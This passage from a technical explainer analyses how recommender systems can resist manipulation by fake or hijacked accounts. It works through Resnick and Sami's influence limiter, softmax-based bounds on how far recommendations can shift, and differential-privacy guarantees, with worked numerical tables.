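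Since no account can do more than c/n of net damage, n fake accounts can do at most c in total. Resnick and Sami call this (n, c)-robustness. "Damage" here means added prediction error, so a change that makes predictions more accurate doesn't count as damage. This definition avoids a weakness of the instability measure, which treats a corrected typing mistake the same as a paid-for edit.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, error is the squared difference between the prediction and the user's rating, and the operator chooses c = 1 and n = 100. A new account then starts with an allowance of 0.01. If a film's prediction is 0.5 and the account gives it a 1, the prediction can rise only to about 0.51, because the error would then be 0.01 higher if the user hated the film. If the user loves the film, the error falls by about 0.01 and the account's allowance doubles. After about eight successes, the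 account can move a prediction from 0.5 to 1.

#### The price of caution

The limiter also reduces the influence of honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each genuine rater, in total over all the items they rate, is at most on the order of log(n/c). The logarithm comes from the repeated doubling in the example. With c = 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 only doubles this limit. People who rate hundreds of films soon gain full influence, but those who rate five may never have much.

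Resnick and Sami (2008) show in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 1,024 accounts guess at random whether a user will like each of ten films, on average one will get all ten right. The system can't yet distinguish that account from an expert, so it has to limit the expert's influence too.

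If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a robust system must discard everything that genuine raters contribute. A service that wants this protection has to make accounts scarce, for example by requiring a purchase, because no algorithm can make them scarce.

#### Spending earned credit

The limiter restricts the net damage a rater can do across all items, not the change to any single one. A seller could rate fifty films honestly to build up reputation, then use it to promote a fifty-first. Resnick and Sami accept this because the same mechanism lets informative raters gain influence. The seller would at least have improved the user's other predictions, but a thief who takes over a trusted account can use reputation that its owner earned.

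Resnick and Sami's measure also counts only a rating's immediate effect. In a collaborative filter, a false rating can also change how the system processes later ratings. They consider this a more serious threat in recommenders than in the prediction markets that inspired the method, but leave protection against it for future work.

Repeated attacks are less of a problem because the budget covers an account's whole history and doesn't reset after each retraining. Christiano (2016) proves a related result in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions, and the guarantee holds simultaneously for groups with incompatible tastes. That setting differs from predicting ratings, so the result doesn't directly apply to recommenders.

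### Limits from random selection

None of these three guarantees limits the Hellinger distance H between a target user's recommendation distributions, but a softmax policy does if an attack can't move the predicted scores far.

#### Small changes in scores

Suppose an attack moves no score by more than delta. Each term exp(beta × score) then changes by a factor between exp(−beta × delta) and exp(beta × delta), and so does the sum of these terms. An item's probability is its own term divided by the sum, so its new probability q is at least exp(−2 × beta × delta) times its old probability p. It follows that

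√(p × q) ≥ p × exp(−beta × delta).

The old probabilities add up to 1, so adding this inequality over all items gives

H² ≤ 1 − exp(−beta × delta).

This bound is simple but loose. To sharpen it, let g be the square root of the factor by which an item's term changes. It lies between a = exp(−beta × delta / 2) and b = exp(beta × delta / 2), so (b − g)(g − a) can't be negative. Averaging over the old distribution, and using ab = 1, gives

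average of g² ≤ (a + b) × (average of g) − 1.

The sum of √(p × q) equals the average of g divided by the square root of the average of g². Under this constraint, its smallest possible value is 2/(a + b), so

H² ≤ 1 − 2 / (exp(beta × delta / 2) + exp(−beta × delta / 2)).

In the small example, editing a rating from 3 to 5 raises X's score by 0.67. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so this has the same effect as raising X's score by 0.33 and lowering A's and B's by 0.33. We can therefore set delta to 0.33.

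| Beta | Simple limit on H | Sharper limit on H | Actual H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Both limits favour a low beta, whereas Sharma and colleagues reported that average instability fell as beta rose. These results can both be true because the limits must hold for every user, including one whose top two items are almost tied, while an average can hide the few users whom a high beta leaves exposed.

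A low beta also makes recommendations less useful. Under the sharper limit, keeping H below 0.05 when delta is 0.33 requires a beta of about 0.42. At that setting, a film with a predicted score of 5 is only about five times as likely to appear as one with a score of 1. In a catalogue of thousands of films, the user's favourites would hardly ever appear.

The operator also needs a reliable value for delta. One edit can move a score by 20 points if the model has no penalty on long vectors, as shown in the section on target users. Clipping scores to between 1 and 5 guarantees only that delta is at most 4, so H is at most 0.86 when beta is 1.

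#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, a standard originally designed to protect personal data, limits one person's effect on the output directly. A randomised system satisfies it at user level, with parameter epsilon, if

P(output in S | data D) ≤ exp(epsilon) × P(output in S | data D′)

for every set of outputs S and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one user's whole profile. A smaller epsilon gives stronger protection. For personal recommendations, the condition has to exclude the target user's own profile, since the system would otherwise be unable to respond to their tastes.

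If an attacker alters m other profiles, we can change them one at a time and apply the condition at each step. Every item's new probability q is then at least exp(−m × epsilon) times its old probability p, so

√(p × q) ≥ p × exp(−m × epsilon / 2).

Adding over all items gives

H² ≤ 1 − exp(−m × epsilon / 2).

The sharper argument works here too, with m × epsilon in place of beta × delta. The table uses an epsilon of 0.1.

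| Altered profiles | Simple limit on H | Sharper limit on H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

At 60 profiles, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Even under the sharper limit, keeping H below 0.1 against that many profiles requires an epsilon of about 0.005. An attacker who can open accounts cheaply can add enough profiles to make the guarantee useless, whatever epsilon the operator has chosen.

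Unlike PORE's theorem, this guarantee allows any change to a profile, so it applies equally to fake profiles and edits to genuine ones, including hijacked accounts with long, honest histories.

The guarantee weakens with repeated training. An altered profile can affect what people see, which affects the ratings they give and therefore what the system learns in the next round. If epsilon covers everything the system shows to other users in one round, the guarantee for k rounds uses k × epsilon. With an epsilon of 0.1 per round, the sharper limit for a single altered profile rises from 0.04 to 0.76 after 30 nightly rounds.

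The limit on the influence of m profiles also applies to honest users. Suppose the shop with the faulty pushchair adopts a system in which altering 46 profiles can't push H above 0.1. If the shop had been recommending the pushchair 99% of the time, it would still recommend it at least 94% of the time after 46 owners changed their ratings to 1.
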